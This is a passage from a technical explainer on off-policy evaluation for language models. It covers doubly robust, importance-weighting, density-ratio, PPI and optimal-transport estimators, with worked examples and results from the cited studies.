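The random error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The bias becomes negligible in a large log if the product of the reward model's and the propensity model's typical errors shrinks faster than that, which is called the product-rate condition. The condition holds if each error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, so an analyst can use flexible models that learn too slowly to be trusted alone. A very accurate reward model can also make up for a less accurate propensity model.

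With 20,000 ratings, $n^{-1/4}$ is about 0.084. An 8% error in the propensity of a whole response is very small, because over 200 tokens it allows an error of only about 0.04% per token if the errors all have the same direction. If $\rho - 1$ is typically 6.3 instead, the reward model's typical error must be about 0.001 to give the same limit on the bias.

The bias formula also assumes that neither model was trained on the ratings it is applied to. A reward model that had memorized the log would predict every logged rating exactly. The correction would then be zero, and DR would reduce to the direct method, with the same errors on new responses.

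The proof by Xu and colleagues for preference data shows what independence achieves. Their argument splits the estimate into four parts, which for single responses are:

- the DR estimate with the true propensities and true average ratings, which is unbiased;
- the errors in the weights times the random disagreement among raters;
- the reward model's average error on the target's responses, minus the same average computed from the log with true weights;
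- the errors in the weights times the reward model's errors.

The second and third parts average to zero if the models are fitted on separate data, so only the last part causes bias. Cross-fitting provides that separate data. Xu and colleagues credit the method to Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues (2018), who proposed using machine learning for both models. Cross-fitting does not address the last part, so it cannot remove the bias when both models are wrong for other reasons.

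### When both models are slightly wrong

Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, tested DR with two models that looked reasonable but were both wrong. They estimated a population's average outcome when half the outcomes were missing. This is off-policy evaluation with two actions, "observe" and "do not observe", and a target policy that always observes.

Each outcome and its probability of being observed depended on four random variables. The true average was 210, compared with 200 among the observed outcomes. The analyst saw only distorted versions of the four variables and used them to fit a linear regression for the outcome and a logistic regression for the propensity. Ordinary checks gave little sign that either model was wrong. In one sample of 200, the linear regression explained 81% of the variation in the observed outcomes, and each wrong model's predictions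 had a correlation of about 0.9 with the correct model's predictions.

The table shows the errors over 1,000 simulated samples with both models wrong.

| Estimator | RMS error, 200 records | RMS error, 1,000 records | Median error, 200 records | Median error, 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 3.26 | 1.72 | 2.24 | 1.15 |
| Self-normalized IPS | 8.35 | 12.10 | 3.32 | 2.80 |
| DR | 12.96 | 157.21 | 3.54 | 5.32 |

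With 1,000 records and at least one correct model, the doubly robust (DR) estimator had a root-mean-square error of at most 1.75, so double robustness worked as expected. When both models were wrong, DR was worse than either of the methods it combines, and more data made it worse. With 1,000 records, the direct method's bias was more than half its standard deviation, enough to make ordinary confidence intervals misleading.

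Several of the statisticians who had developed these methods wrote the main reply, *Comment* (Robins, Sued and colleagues, 2007). They blamed the extreme variation in the weights, which they had warned about before. When they repeated the simulation, one sample of 1,000 had a record with a true weight of 38.7 and an estimated weight of 17,068. The DR estimate for that sample was −2,213, while the direct method gave 206. Removing this sample and one other reduced the DR variance from 6,854 to 890. A few samples can therefore dominate the average error, and they cautioned that 1,000 simulations are too few to measure it reliably.

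They also argued that the design favored the direct method because the four variables predicted the outcome almost perfectly and the wrong regression happened to extrapolate well to the missing outcomes. To check this, they swapped the observed and missing outcomes, so the analyst saw exactly the outcomes that had been missing before. The table gives RMS errors for 1,000 records with both models wrong, calculated from their mean squared errors.

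| Estimator | Original design | Roles reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| Self-normalized IPS | 11.5 | 4.0 |
| DR | 84 | 3.4 |
| DR through a weighted regression | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| DR through a weighted regression with the propensity as an extra predictor | 2.8 | 3.0 |

Every DR estimator tested beat the direct method in the reversed design. In the original design, the direct method won, but the two weighted regressions avoided severe errors. They fit the outcome model so that its weighted errors on the observed data add up to zero. The DR correction is then zero, and the estimate is an average of predictions. If the predictions must lie between 0 and 1, the estimate must too, however extreme the weights. An evaluator of language models can do the same by using importance weights when fitting the reward model.

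Another reply, *Comment* (Tsiatis and Davidian, 2007), described the dispute as part of a longer-running division between "likelihood-oriented" and "weighting-based" schools of statistics. The two simulations don't settle that dispute, because which method did better depended on how well the regression extrapolated, and an analyst with a real log usually can't check that.

When the weights vary this much, Robins and colleagues think no single estimate is adequate. They recommend either giving up on estimating the average or reporting how the estimate changes with the models. One way to report this is to compute the DR estimate with every combination of several propensity models and several reward models. If one of the propensity models is right, the estimates that use it should agree across reward models, apart from random error. The same holds for a correct reward model.

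An analyst could apply this to a language model by combining, say, three stand-ins for the logging policy with three automatic judges. Large disagreements among the resulting estimates would show that the answer depends on the choice of models. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because noisy estimates can hide real differences and similar judges may make the same mistake.

### Fitting the reward model to estimated propensities

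When an analyst estimates the propensities from the log, the best reward model changes too. In the example with 60 A's and 40 B's, the target always gives A, and the logged A's have an average rating of 0.7. If the reward model predicts $\hat r$ for A, DR with the true propensity of 0.5 gives

$$\hat r + \frac{60}{100} \times \frac{1}{0.5}\,(0.7 - \hat r) = 0.84 - 0.2\,\hat r$$

Here, the reward model's prediction $\hat r$ determines how much of the error from the surplus of A's remains. With the estimated propensity of 0.6, the estimate is 0.70 for any $\hat r$, because estimating the propensity has already removed that error.

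In *Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy*, Lee and Paik (2024) estimate the propensities by maximum likelihood, then choose the reward model that minimizes the large-sample variance of the doubly robust estimate. When fitting the reward model, they add terms for the part of the noise that the estimated propensities already remove. These terms do not appear in the final estimate.

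The resulting estimator is still doubly robust. If the propensity model can match the logging policy, the estimator has the lowest large-sample variance of any DR estimator with the same fitted propensities, even if the reward model is wrong. If both models are right, its variance is the lowest possible.

Lee and Paik measured each estimator's mean squared error relative to that of IPS with the true propensities. In a synthetic task with 10 actions and 10,000 records, where the propensity model was correct and the reward model was wrong, IPS with estimated propensities had 76% of the baseline error. An earlier DR method, which minimizes variance but ignores the effect of estimating the propensities, had 74%, and their new method had 68%.

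A second test resembles a log from a pool of models where the analyst can re-score every model but doesn't know how much each one contributed. The logging policy followed a known classifier 40% of the time and otherwise chose at random, and the analyst had to estimate only the 40% share. The new method had the lowest error on all six datasets, but its advantage over the earlier DR method was at most 2.6% of the baseline error.

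Both tests used a correct propensity model, so they show how to estimate more efficiently with good propensities. Neither the tests nor the theorem about variance shows what happens when the logging policy is wrong.

### From single ratings to human preferences

Bhargava and colleagues proposed an early DR estimator for logged human feedback on language models and proved that it is doubly robust. In simulations with seven possible responses, they added increasing noise to the reward model's features. The direct method became less accurate than the weighting methods, but the noise affected DR less.

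DR was not the best method in their test on language-model responses. They took 500 prompts from Nectar, a dataset with seven responses per prompt from popular models. The probabilities that Microsoft's Phi-3 gave those seven responses defined the logging policy, and the target policies were blends of Phi-3 and Meta's Llama 3. For lists of more than two responses, weighting by the unordered set of responses had the lowest error, followed by DR. For pairs, the direct method did well because most preferences were close to 50%, which made a constant guess of 50% hard to beat.

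Other models had written the responses, and Phi-3 only supplied the probabilities. The propensities were correct by definition, so the test provides little evidence about using Phi-3 as a substitute for the models that wrote the text.

At the opposite extreme, the logging probabilities can be known exactly. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, consider crowdsourced data in which a program randomly assigns texts to readers. If each reader gets one of 5,000 texts with equal probability, every text has a propensity of 1/5,000, regardless of who wrote it. DR is then unbiased even if the reward model is wrong, and an analyst can train that model on other data, even if those data are confounded.

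Lin and colleagues show that including a reward model reduces the variance only if the model predicts better than a constant and the analyst generates many more texts than there are ratings.

Random assignment removes confounding, but it doesn't create overlap. Lin and colleagues require that the target never writes a text with zero probability of assignment. Taken literally, this rules out almost any language model, since it can write texts outside the 5,000. An analyst could treat the 5,000 texts as a sample from a larger population, but would then need to know how likely each text was to be written, which is the original problem.

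### A doubly robust estimator for pairs

For preference pairs, Xu and colleagues estimate the target's win rate against the logging policy, as the IPS formula for pairs does. Again, $z$ is 1 if the rater chose $y_1$ and 0 if $y_2$. Let $g(x,y,y')$ be the probability that raters prefer $y$ to $y'$, and let $\hat g$ be a model of it. Each logged pair contributes

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{a=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\bigl[\hat g(x,y,y_a)\bigr] + \frac{1}{2}\bigl[\hat w(y_1) - \hat w(y_2)\bigr]\bigl[z - \hat g(x,y_1,y_2)\bigr]$$

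where $\hat w$ is the importance weight with the analyst's propensities. For the first term, the analyst generates new responses from the target and uses the preference model to compare them with both logged responses. The second term corrects the preference model with the human's actual choice. The two weights have opposite signs because if $y_1$ does better than predicted, $y_2$ does worse.

Suppose the weights are 3 and 0.5 and the model gives $y_1$ a 60% chance of winning. If the rater chooses $y_1$, the correction is ½ × 2.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. If the rater chooses $y_2$, it is ½ × 2.5 × (−0.6) = −0.75. When the two weights are equal, the correction is zero.

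The estimator assumes that both responses are independent draws from one policy, so it has the same problem as IPS with logs that always pair different models. Xu and colleagues also assume that the importance weights, with true and estimated propensities alike, stay below a fixed limit. The mean squared error is then

$$\text{MSE} = \text{lowest possible} + O\!\left(\frac{\lVert \hat g - g\rVert}{n}\right) + O\!\left(\frac{\lVert \hat\pi_0/\pi_0 - 1\rVert}{n}\right) + O\!\left(\lVert \hat\pi_0/\pi_0 - 1\rVert^2\,\lVert \hat g - g\rVert^2\right)$$

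where the double bars denote root-mean-square errors. The lowest possible error itself shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so more data removes everything except the last term. That term is the squared bias, and it vanishes if either model is right.

This theorem relies heavily on its limit on the weights. A propensity that is ten times too low contributes an error of 0.9 on this scale, and one that is a thousand times too low contributes 0.999, although the second distorts the weight a hundred times as much. The constants hidden by the $O$ notation account for this difference, since the theorem's bound on the bias grows in proportion to the largest allowed weight, which could be enormous for long text.

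### Why the error counts directly in DPO

Xu and colleagues also use the estimator for training. Their method, doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO), maximizes the estimated win rate with a penalty for moving too far from the logging policy. They compare it with two standard methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a model to earn high scores from a learned reward model, while DPO expresses the reward through the policy itself:

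$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\hat\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the trained policy and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps it close to $\pi_0$. Using $\hat\pi_0$ instead of $\pi_0$ changes the reward by $\beta \log \rho$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response whose propensity is underestimated by a factor of 7.3 gets about 0.2 too much reward compared with one whose propensity is correct, and DPO has no second model to correct this error.

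The theorem limits how far each trained policy can fall short of the best one. It assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two rewards. Apart from terms that shrink with more data or a suitable choice of $\beta$, the limits depend on the models' errors as follows:

| Method | Contribution of model errors |
|---|---|
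| PPO | $\lVert \hat r - r\rVert$ |
| DPO | $\lVert \hat\pi_0/\pi_0 - 1\rVert$ |
| DRPO | $\lVert \hat\pi_0/\pi_0 - 1\rVert \times \lVert \hat r - r\rVert$ |

If both errors are 0.1, the contribution is 0.1 for PPO and DPO but 0.01 for DRPO. DRPO's contribution is the product of the two errors, which is smaller than either error only when both are below 1, so its advantage holds for small errors and can disappear for large ones. These figures are also upper bounds, and a smaller bound doesn't guarantee a better model. For DPO, however, Xu and colleagues argue that a fixed error in the logging policy leaves a shortfall that more data cannot remove.

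### Tests on movie reviews, summaries and dialogue

To test the estimator against a known answer, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a model with 125 million parameters, on IMDb movie reviews and used it as the logging policy. It wrote pairs of continuations from the first five words of a review, and a sentiment classifier that favored positive text supplied the preferences. They then trained the target policy from the same model with DPO. Its true win rate against the logging policy was 0.681.

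The experiment ran 500 simulations for each of the four combinations of right and wrong propensities and preference models. The right propensities came from the fine-tuned model and the wrong ones from the original GPT-Neo. The right preference model was the one that had generated the labels, and the wrong one returned random numbers between 0 and 1. With both right, the error was close to zero by 1,500 pairs. With only one right, it fell substantially as the log grew. With both wrong, it was much larger and hardly improved beyond 800 pairs.

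Xu and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B. The table converts their mean squared errors to RMS errors in the estimated win rate.

| | 500 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 2,000 pairs | 3,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Wrong preference model | 0.158 | 0.137 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| Wrong logging policy | 0.259 | 0.146 | 0.116 | 0.092 |
| Both wrong | 0.515 | 0.263 | 0.208 | 0.214 |

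With 500 pairs and both models wrong, the estimate was worse than always answering 0.5, which can never be off by more than 0.5.

The second row does not quite fit the theory, which predicts that the error will keep shrinking when the logging policy is right. Instead, it stopped at about 0.13. A likely reason is that Xu and colleagues capped the weights at 100 when the logging policy was right and at 40 when it was wrong. Capping adds bias, so an analyst who has to cap the weights depends on the reward model even when the propensities are exact.

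The other experiments compared trained models. For summaries of Reddit posts, the stand-in for the logging policy was a model fine-tuned on a filtered part of the data. A GPT-4o-based judge preferred DRPO's summaries to those of seven DPO variants in 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons, and DRPO also clearly beat PPO and standard DPO. For dialogue, Xu and colleagues used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and fitted the stand-in to both preferred and rejected responses. With a Bradley–Terry preference model, DRPO won 57% of comparisons with PPO and roughly matched DPO. With a more general preference model, it did best. On a broader set of instructions, it roughly matched DPO variants designed for noisy labels.

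A single Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters stood in for all the Anthropic models that wrote the dialogue data. This setup is much closer to the problem of an unknown, mixed logging policy than the IMDb test. But nobody knows the true propensities, so the experiment can't show how wrong the stand-in was or whether the DR correction compensated for it. Xu and colleagues also kept every weight between 0.04 and 2.5 during training, which limits the damage from wrong propensities even without the DR correction.

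The IMDb test does check estimated values, but under favorable conditions. One known model generated the whole log, and the target was a further-trained version of it. The test therefore supports double robustness when the logging policy is a single model and the target stays fairly close to it, but it did not cover mixed sources or poor overlap. The wrong preference model was also unusual because its answers were unrelated to the text, whereas a real judge makes systematic mistakes, such as overrating long answers.

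### Why both models tend to fail on the same responses

Double robustness is sometimes described as giving the analyst two chances to be right, as in a 2005 paper by Heejung Bang and James Robins that Kang and Schafer quote. For language models, the two chances are probably not independent, because the logging-policy model and the reward model are both least reliable on responses unlike those in the log.

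A reward model has to extrapolate to a style of answer that raters have rarely seen. A propensity model fitted to the log also has few such answers to learn from, and it has to estimate a very small probability, so a small absolute error can change the weight by a large factor. Kang and Schafer describe both weaknesses in their own setting. If the analyst fine-tunes both models from the same base model on the same log, they may share other weaknesses too.

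Suppose 90% of the target's responses resemble the log and 10% are in a new style. The analyst's models make these errors:

| | Familiar style | New style |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the target's responses | 90% | 10% |
| $\rho - 1$ | 0.1 | 4 |
| Reward model's prediction is too high by | 0.02 | 0.30 |

The direct method overstates the target's value by 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.048. DR understates it by 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 4 × 0.30 ≈ 0.122, about two and a half times as much, and almost all of that comes from the new style. If the two models' errors were unrelated, DR's bias would be the product of their average errors, 0.49 × 0.048 ≈ 0.024, which is about half the direct method's bias.

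The problem may not be visible in a single log. If the true weight of a response in the new style is 1,000, a log of 20,000 responses contains two of them on average, and about one log in seven contains none. In a log with none, the reward model's error on the new style goes uncorrected. In the other logs, each new-style response has an estimated weight of 5,000 and lowers the estimate by 5,000 × 0.30 / 20,000 = 0.075, instead of the correct 0.015.

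## Can responses be reweighted without any probabilities?

In IPS and DR, the two models' probabilities matter only through their ratio, the importance weight. An analyst can estimate that ratio by comparing two samples, without estimating either probability. The log is a sample of the logging policy's responses, and the target model can generate a second sample by answering the same prompts. If a kind of response is three times as common in the second sample as in the log, its weight should be about 3. Long responses almost never repeat, so the analyst can't count them, but can use a classifier to compare the samples.

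### Turning a classifier's odds into weights

Sondhi, Arbour and Dimmery (2019), in *Balanced Off-Policy Evaluation in General Action Spaces*, describe the method in four steps:

1. Combine the logged responses with the target's responses, labelling the logged ones 0 and the target's 1.
2. Train a classifier to predict the label from the prompt and the response.
3. For each logged response, divide the classifier's probability of label 1 by its probability of label 0.
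4. Use the result as the importance weight in IPS, SNIPS or DR.

The first three steps don't use the ratings. Step 3 follows from Bayes' rule if the two samples are the same size. For unequal samples, Sugiyama, Kanamori and colleagues (2009), in *A Density-ratio Framework for Statistical Data Processing*, give the general formula:

$$\hat w(x,y) = \frac{n_{\text{log}}}{n_{\text{target}}} \cdot \frac{P(\text{target} \mid x, y)}{P(\text{log} \mid x, y)}$$

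Suppose the log for the frozen-rice prompt has 1,000 responses and the target model writes 4,000 new ones.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Logged responses | 800 | 200 |
| New responses from the target | 1,600 | 2,400 |
| Classifier's probability of "target" | 0.667 | 0.923 |
| Odds | 2 | 12 |
| Odds × 1,000/4,000 | 0.5 | 3 |

The last row matches the true weights. Without the correction for sample size, every weight would be four times too large. SNIPS would cancel that error, but IPS would return 2.80 instead of 0.70.

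*Density Ratio Estimation in Machine Learning* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori, 2012) devotes one chapter to this use of classifiers and others to methods that fit the ratio directly. According to the 2009 paper, the reason to avoid estimating the two distributions separately is that estimating a distribution is often harder than the task it serves. The difference is large for text, because a propensity model has to distinguish a response with probability $10^{-80}$ from one with probability $10^{-82}$, while a classifier only has to identify which of two sources a response resembles.

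The method suits logs of mixed or unknown origin because the classifier treats the whole log as one source. The analyst doesn't need to know which models wrote the responses or in what shares, and the resulting weight is the balanced weight. Best-of-n sampling and text filters need no separate correction, because the classifier is trained on the responses left after those steps. Confounding remains a problem, since the weights depend only on the prompt and the response.

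Sondhi and colleagues also derive bounds that link the bias and variance of the estimate to the classifier's loss. An analyst can therefore choose between classifiers by how well they predict the labels of held-out responses. The theory requires weights that are independent of the ratings, which the analyst can ensure by training the classifier on separate data.

Sondhi and colleagues compared classifier weights with estimated propensities on standard prediction datasets. When the action was one of a few labels, classifier weights usually gave a lower root-mean-square error, with slightly more bias. When the action was a number, their error was less than a third as large on two of the datasets. The second comparison favored the classifier because the propensity model assumed that actions followed a bell curve around a predicted value, while the logging policy drew them from the training labels.

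### When the classifier is too accurate

Weights of this kind are useful only if the classifier often can't tell the two sources apart. Suppose it is right 97% of the time on equal numbers of logged and target responses, about the accuracy that Sun and colleagues achieved when identifying five commercial models. The total variation distance between the two policies is then at least 2 × 0.97 − 1 = 0.94, so they share at most 6% of their probability. In the best case, 6% of the logged responses have a weight of about 17 and the rest have a weight of zero. In general, if the accuracy $a$ is at least 75%, the ESS of a large log is at most

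$$2(1-a)\,n$$

For a log of 20,000 responses, this limit is 1,200 at 97% accuracy and 40 at 99.9%. The true ESS can be much lower.

The estimated weights are also unreliable in this situation. Nearly all the weight falls on a few logged responses that happen to look like the target's. As with authorship classifiers, a small error in the classifier's probability can change such a weight tenfold. For example, raising the probability from 99% to 99.9% raises the weight from 99 to 999.

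A log may also contain no such response. The average estimated weight, which should be 1, is then close to 0, and the IPS estimate is also close to 0. DR's correction almost disappears, so DR gives nearly the same estimate as the direct method. Xiang and colleagues prove that if the average weight is at most $a_n$, DR's error is at least the direct method's error minus $a_n$ times the judge's largest error.

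*Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier with several labels, one for the log and one for each candidate policy, in Meta's advertising system. The log came from one production policy, but auctions and business rules changed the choice of advertisement after ranking, and no propensities were available. Each candidate policy had also served live traffic in a randomized test, so its true click rate was known. With weights capped at 20, the average error was 4.1% of the true value for IPS, about 2% for DR, and 12% to 14% for the direct method.

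This is good evidence that classifier weights can work outside a simulation, but the conditions were easier than for text because an advertisement is one item from a catalogue. The best candidates were nearly tied, and the most accurate method picked the best of the five in 44% of the samples, compared with 20% by chance.

Malmir and colleagues propose measuring the share of the target's choices to which the classifier assigns a low probability of having come from the log, for example below 10%. Their bound on the error includes this share multiplied by the largest possible reward, and collecting more data from the same logging policy doesn't shrink that term. They caution that such checks depend on the classifier's input. If the input leaves out the features on which the policies differ, the classifier will give every response even odds. All the weights will then be 1 and the ESS will be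 at its maximum, whatever the true overlap.

### Weighting on a summary of the response

Leaving out features can also be deliberate. Suppose two models explain how to cool rice with the same frequency and accuracy but in different words. A classifier that reads the full text can separate them by wording alone, although the wording makes no difference to the rating. The analyst can instead give the classifier a summary $e$ of each response, such as its length and factual accuracy, or an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text). The weight becomes

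$$w(x,e) = \frac{\pi(e \mid x)}{\pi_0(e \mid x)}$$

This weight equals the average of the full importance weights over logged responses with that summary, so it varies less than they do. *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq, Doucet and colleagues, 2023) describes an existing method of this kind, marginalized IPS. It is unbiased if the response has no effect on the rating beyond what the prompt and the summary capture.

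A poor summary can break this assumption without changing the weights. Suppose the summary records only whether an answer about frozen rice is short or detailed. The target's detailed answers resemble the log's, except that a third of them give an unsafe storage time, and raters score those 0.3 instead of 0.9. The target's true value is then 0.58, but the weights are still 0.5 and 3 and the estimate is still 0.70, because the log's detailed answers were all safe. If the log records which of several models wrote each response, the analyst can partly test a summary by checking whether responses with the same summary get similar ratings across models, though this can't reveal a fault that only the target has.

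Taufiq and colleagues take the idea to its limit by using the rating itself as the summary. They prove that, with exact weights, their estimate has no higher variance than marginalized IPS, which has no higher variance than ordinary IPS. But the analyst has to estimate the ordinary weights first and then predict them from the rating, so the original problem remains. The method may not reduce the variance either. With thumbs-up ratings, the natural estimate of the new weight is the average ordinary weight of the responses with a thumbs-up. If that average comes from the same log, the result equals the IPS estimate, so any reduction in variance has to come from additional data.

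### Conversations from unknown systems

In a conversation, each reply affects what the person writes next, so the weights must account for every turn. *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* (Jiang, Dai and colleagues, 2021) introduces ENIGMA, a method for logged conversations that requires no knowledge of the systems that produced them. The analyst has the target system write a reply at every turn of the logs, but nobody has to talk to it or rate anything new.

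Let $s$ be the conversation so far, $a$ the logged reply, $s'$ the conversation after the person has answered, and $a'$ the target's reply at that point. ENIGMA looks for weights $\zeta$ that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\bigl[\zeta(s,a)\,\bigl(\nu(s',a') - \nu(s,a)\bigr)\bigr] = 0$$

for every function $\nu$. If the weighted log has the same mix of turns as the target's own conversations, then moving one turn forward with the target's reply leaves that mix unchanged. The average of any quantity $\nu$ must therefore stay the same. To make the condition hold at the start and end, Jiang and colleagues pad all conversations to the same length and join the end of one to the start of the next.

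One neural network represents $\zeta$ and another represents $\nu$. Training alternates between changing $\nu$ to expose a mismatch and changing $\zeta$ to remove it. Both networks build on RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, so that similar conversations get similar weights. The final estimate is the self-normalized average of the ratings. Without normalization, the estimates did not approach the true values.

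Jiang and colleagues tested ENIGMA on two groups of systems. For the first, they trained 24 agents to book flights, varying the training data and settings. Twenty people each had five conversations with every agent and scored them. For the second, they used existing human ratings of 29 small-talk agents on ten measures of quality. ENIGMA estimated each agent's score using only the other agents' conversations. The table shows the average correlation between estimated and human scores. The alternative, self-play, has the agent talk to a simulated customer or to a copy of itself.

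| Test | ENIGMA | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Flight booking, all agents | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Flight booking, better agents only | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| Small talk, all agents | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Small talk, 10% of the conversations | 0.73 | – |
| Small talk, agents similar to the target removed from the log | 0.65 | 0.36 |

The correlation fell by a third in the last row, which is the closest to evaluating a new model from an old log. Jiang and colleagues chose logs from agents similar to the target because no method can be accurate when the true weights are very large. For the same reason, they didn't use the original flight-booking conversations, in which human sellers almost always succeeded. A high correlation doesn't guarantee accurate values, since estimates that were all 0.2 too high would correlate just as well.

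Liu and colleagues avoid weights entirely for agent logs of unknown origin by training a model to simulate the target's runs.

### Correcting a judge without weights

An evaluator who has the target's responses can grade them with an automatic judge. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) then corrects the result by adding the judge's average error on responses that people have rated:

$$\hat V_{\text{PPI}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat r(\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(r_i - \hat r(x_i,y_i)\bigr)$$

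This is DR with every weight set to 1. It works well when the same model wrote both sets of responses. If the rated responses come from another model, the bias is the difference between the judge's average errors on the two models' responses, as Xiang and colleagues point out.

In the frozen-rice example, the judge scores A 0.1 too high and B 0.3 too low. The log is 80% A, so the average correction is 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.3 = −0.02, and PPI lowers the direct estimate from 0.56 to 0.54. The correct adjustment for the target's responses is +0.14, which would give the true value of 0.70. PPI therefore moves the estimate away from the true value, and rating more of the old model's responses would not help.

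Bias can arise even if the judge treats both models alike. Suppose it approves 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If 40% of the old model's answers are good, the judge approves 54% of them, so the correction is 0.40 − 0.54 = −0.14. If 80% of the new model's answers are good, the judge approves 78%, and PPI gives 0.78 − 0.14 = 0.64 instead of 0.80. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) states that PPI needs the judge's errors to have the same distribution in the calibration data and the test data. That condition fails here because a larger share of the new model's answers are good. Using the two approval rates separately gives the right value, (0.78 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.80, but only if those rates are the same for both models' answers.

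### Matching responses by meaning

Xiang and colleagues' method, OTROPE, replaces PPI's equal weights with weights based on similarity:

$$\hat V_{\text{OTROPE}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat r(\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i^*\,\bigl(r_i - \hat r(x_i,y_i)\bigr)$$

The weights $w_i^*$ are never negative and add up to 1. They come from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from one arrangement to another at the lowest cost. Let $c_{ij}$ be the distance between the embeddings of logged response $i$ and target response $j$, and let $\Gamma_{ij}$ be the amount of weight moved from one to the other. OTROPE minimizes

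$$\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}\,c_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \Gamma_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}, \qquad w_i = \sum_j \Gamma_{ij}, \qquad \Gamma_{ij} \ge 0$$

Each target response must receive the same amount of weight, but any logged response may supply it, so the optimal plan takes all of it from the nearest logged response. The weight $w_i^*$ is the share of target responses whose nearest neighbor in the log is response $i$. In effect, OTROPE adjusts the judge's score for each target response by the judge's error on the most similar response that people have rated. Xiang and colleagues run a smoothed version, which spreads the weight over several neighbors.

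Suppose the target phrases its answers about frozen rice differently from the log, so an importance weight based on exact wording is useless. If its short answers are still closest to the log's short answers, and its detailed answers to the log's detailed ones, the weights total 0.4 and 0.6, the correction is 0.14, and the estimate is exactly 0.70.

The proof that OTROPE converges to the true value requires overlap between the embeddings, which is easier to satisfy than overlap between texts. It also requires the judge's error to be a smooth function of the embedding. If $\delta(u)$ is the error on a response with embedding $u$, there must be a constant $L$ such that

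$$|\delta(u) - \delta(v)| \le L\,\lVert u - v\rVert$$

for any two embeddings $u$ and $v$. This is the assumption about summaries again, with the judge's error in place of the rating. It can fail if one wrong digit changes the rating but barely changes the embedding. The theory also gives each response a single true rating, whereas human votes on the same response can differ.

Without the smoothness assumption, OTROPE still converges if the judge's largest error shrinks to zero. This result holds for any nonnegative weights that add up to 1, including PPI's equal weights. Xiang and colleagues call the two convergence results, with and without the assumption, double robustness.

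Convergence can be very slow. With embeddings of $d$ dimensions, the error is at most of the order of

$$N^{-1/2} + n^{-1/d_0} + N^{-1/d}$$

where $d_0$ is the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the logged embeddings vary. Xiang and colleagues estimate it at 24 for their Chatbot Arena data. Halving $n^{-1/24}$ takes $2^{24}$, or about 17 million, times as many rated responses, while halving an ordinary sampling error takes four times as many. This is an upper bound, so the actual error may shrink faster.

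### Tests of OTROPE

In a simulation, Xiang and colleagues gave OTROPE an ideal summary, consisting of the two numbers that determined the expected rating. With 1,000 ratings and a moderate difference between the policies, OTROPE's average error was about 0.2, compared with 1.1 for DR and 2.1 for PPI.

Xiang and colleagues ran a test on real models using human votes from Chatbot Arena. The log had responses by Koala-13B, an early open model, and the targets were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The value to estimate was each target's win rate against four other open models. They knew the votes on the targets' responses but used them only to check the estimates. The judge, which they call a mixture of experts, was a small network that combined the verdicts of five language models with fewer than 15 billion parameters each.

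Another experiment used RewardBench 2, a benchmark for models that score responses. The log came from three open models, and the target was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a mixture of Claude and human writers. The table shows the mean absolute error over ten repetitions, with the standard deviation in parentheses. PPI++ is a version of PPI that adjusts how much it relies on the judge.

| Method | Arena, GPT-4 | Arena, GPT-3.5 Turbo | RewardBench 2, Claude | RewardBench 2, Claude and humans |
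|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 0.414 (0.002) | 0.272 (0.001) | 0.273 (0.008) | 0.263 (0.006) |
| DR | 0.088 (0.007) | 0.065 (0.004) | 0.125 (0.003) | 0.129 (0.008) |
| PPI | 0.086 (0.007) | 0.075 (0.005) | 0.139 (0.001) | 0.105 (0.006) |
| PPI++ | 0.301 (0.004) | 0.196 (0.003) | 0.138 (0.001) | 0.116 (0.003) |
| OTROPE | 0.049 (0.018) | 0.010 (0.007) | 0.103 (0.077) | 0.071 (0.046) |

OTROPE had the lowest average error in every column, but its results on RewardBench 2 varied greatly between repetitions. For Claude, its average error was 0.022 lower than DR's, a difference about as large as the standard error of OTROPE's average. The log also covered the target poorly on RewardBench 2. A typical target response was almost six times as far from the nearest logged response as from the nearest other target response, while on Chatbot Arena the two distances were about equal. Poor coverage may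 have contributed to the variation, because a few logged responses at the edge can end up with much of the weight.

On both benchmarks, each repetition reused most of the same rated responses, for example 1,600 of 1,615 on Chatbot Arena and 1,400 of 1,408 for Claude. The standard deviations are therefore a poor guide to how much the results would change with a new log.

The token probabilities were unavailable, so IPS and DR used classifier weights. The table therefore doesn't show how OTROPE compares with methods that use accurate propensities. The classifier weights also seem to have had little effect. IPS probably underestimated both Arena targets, in which case its estimates were about 0.34 for each, although the true win rates were 0.755 and 0.607. DR and PPI had almost the same error for GPT-4, as expected if the weights were nearly equal.

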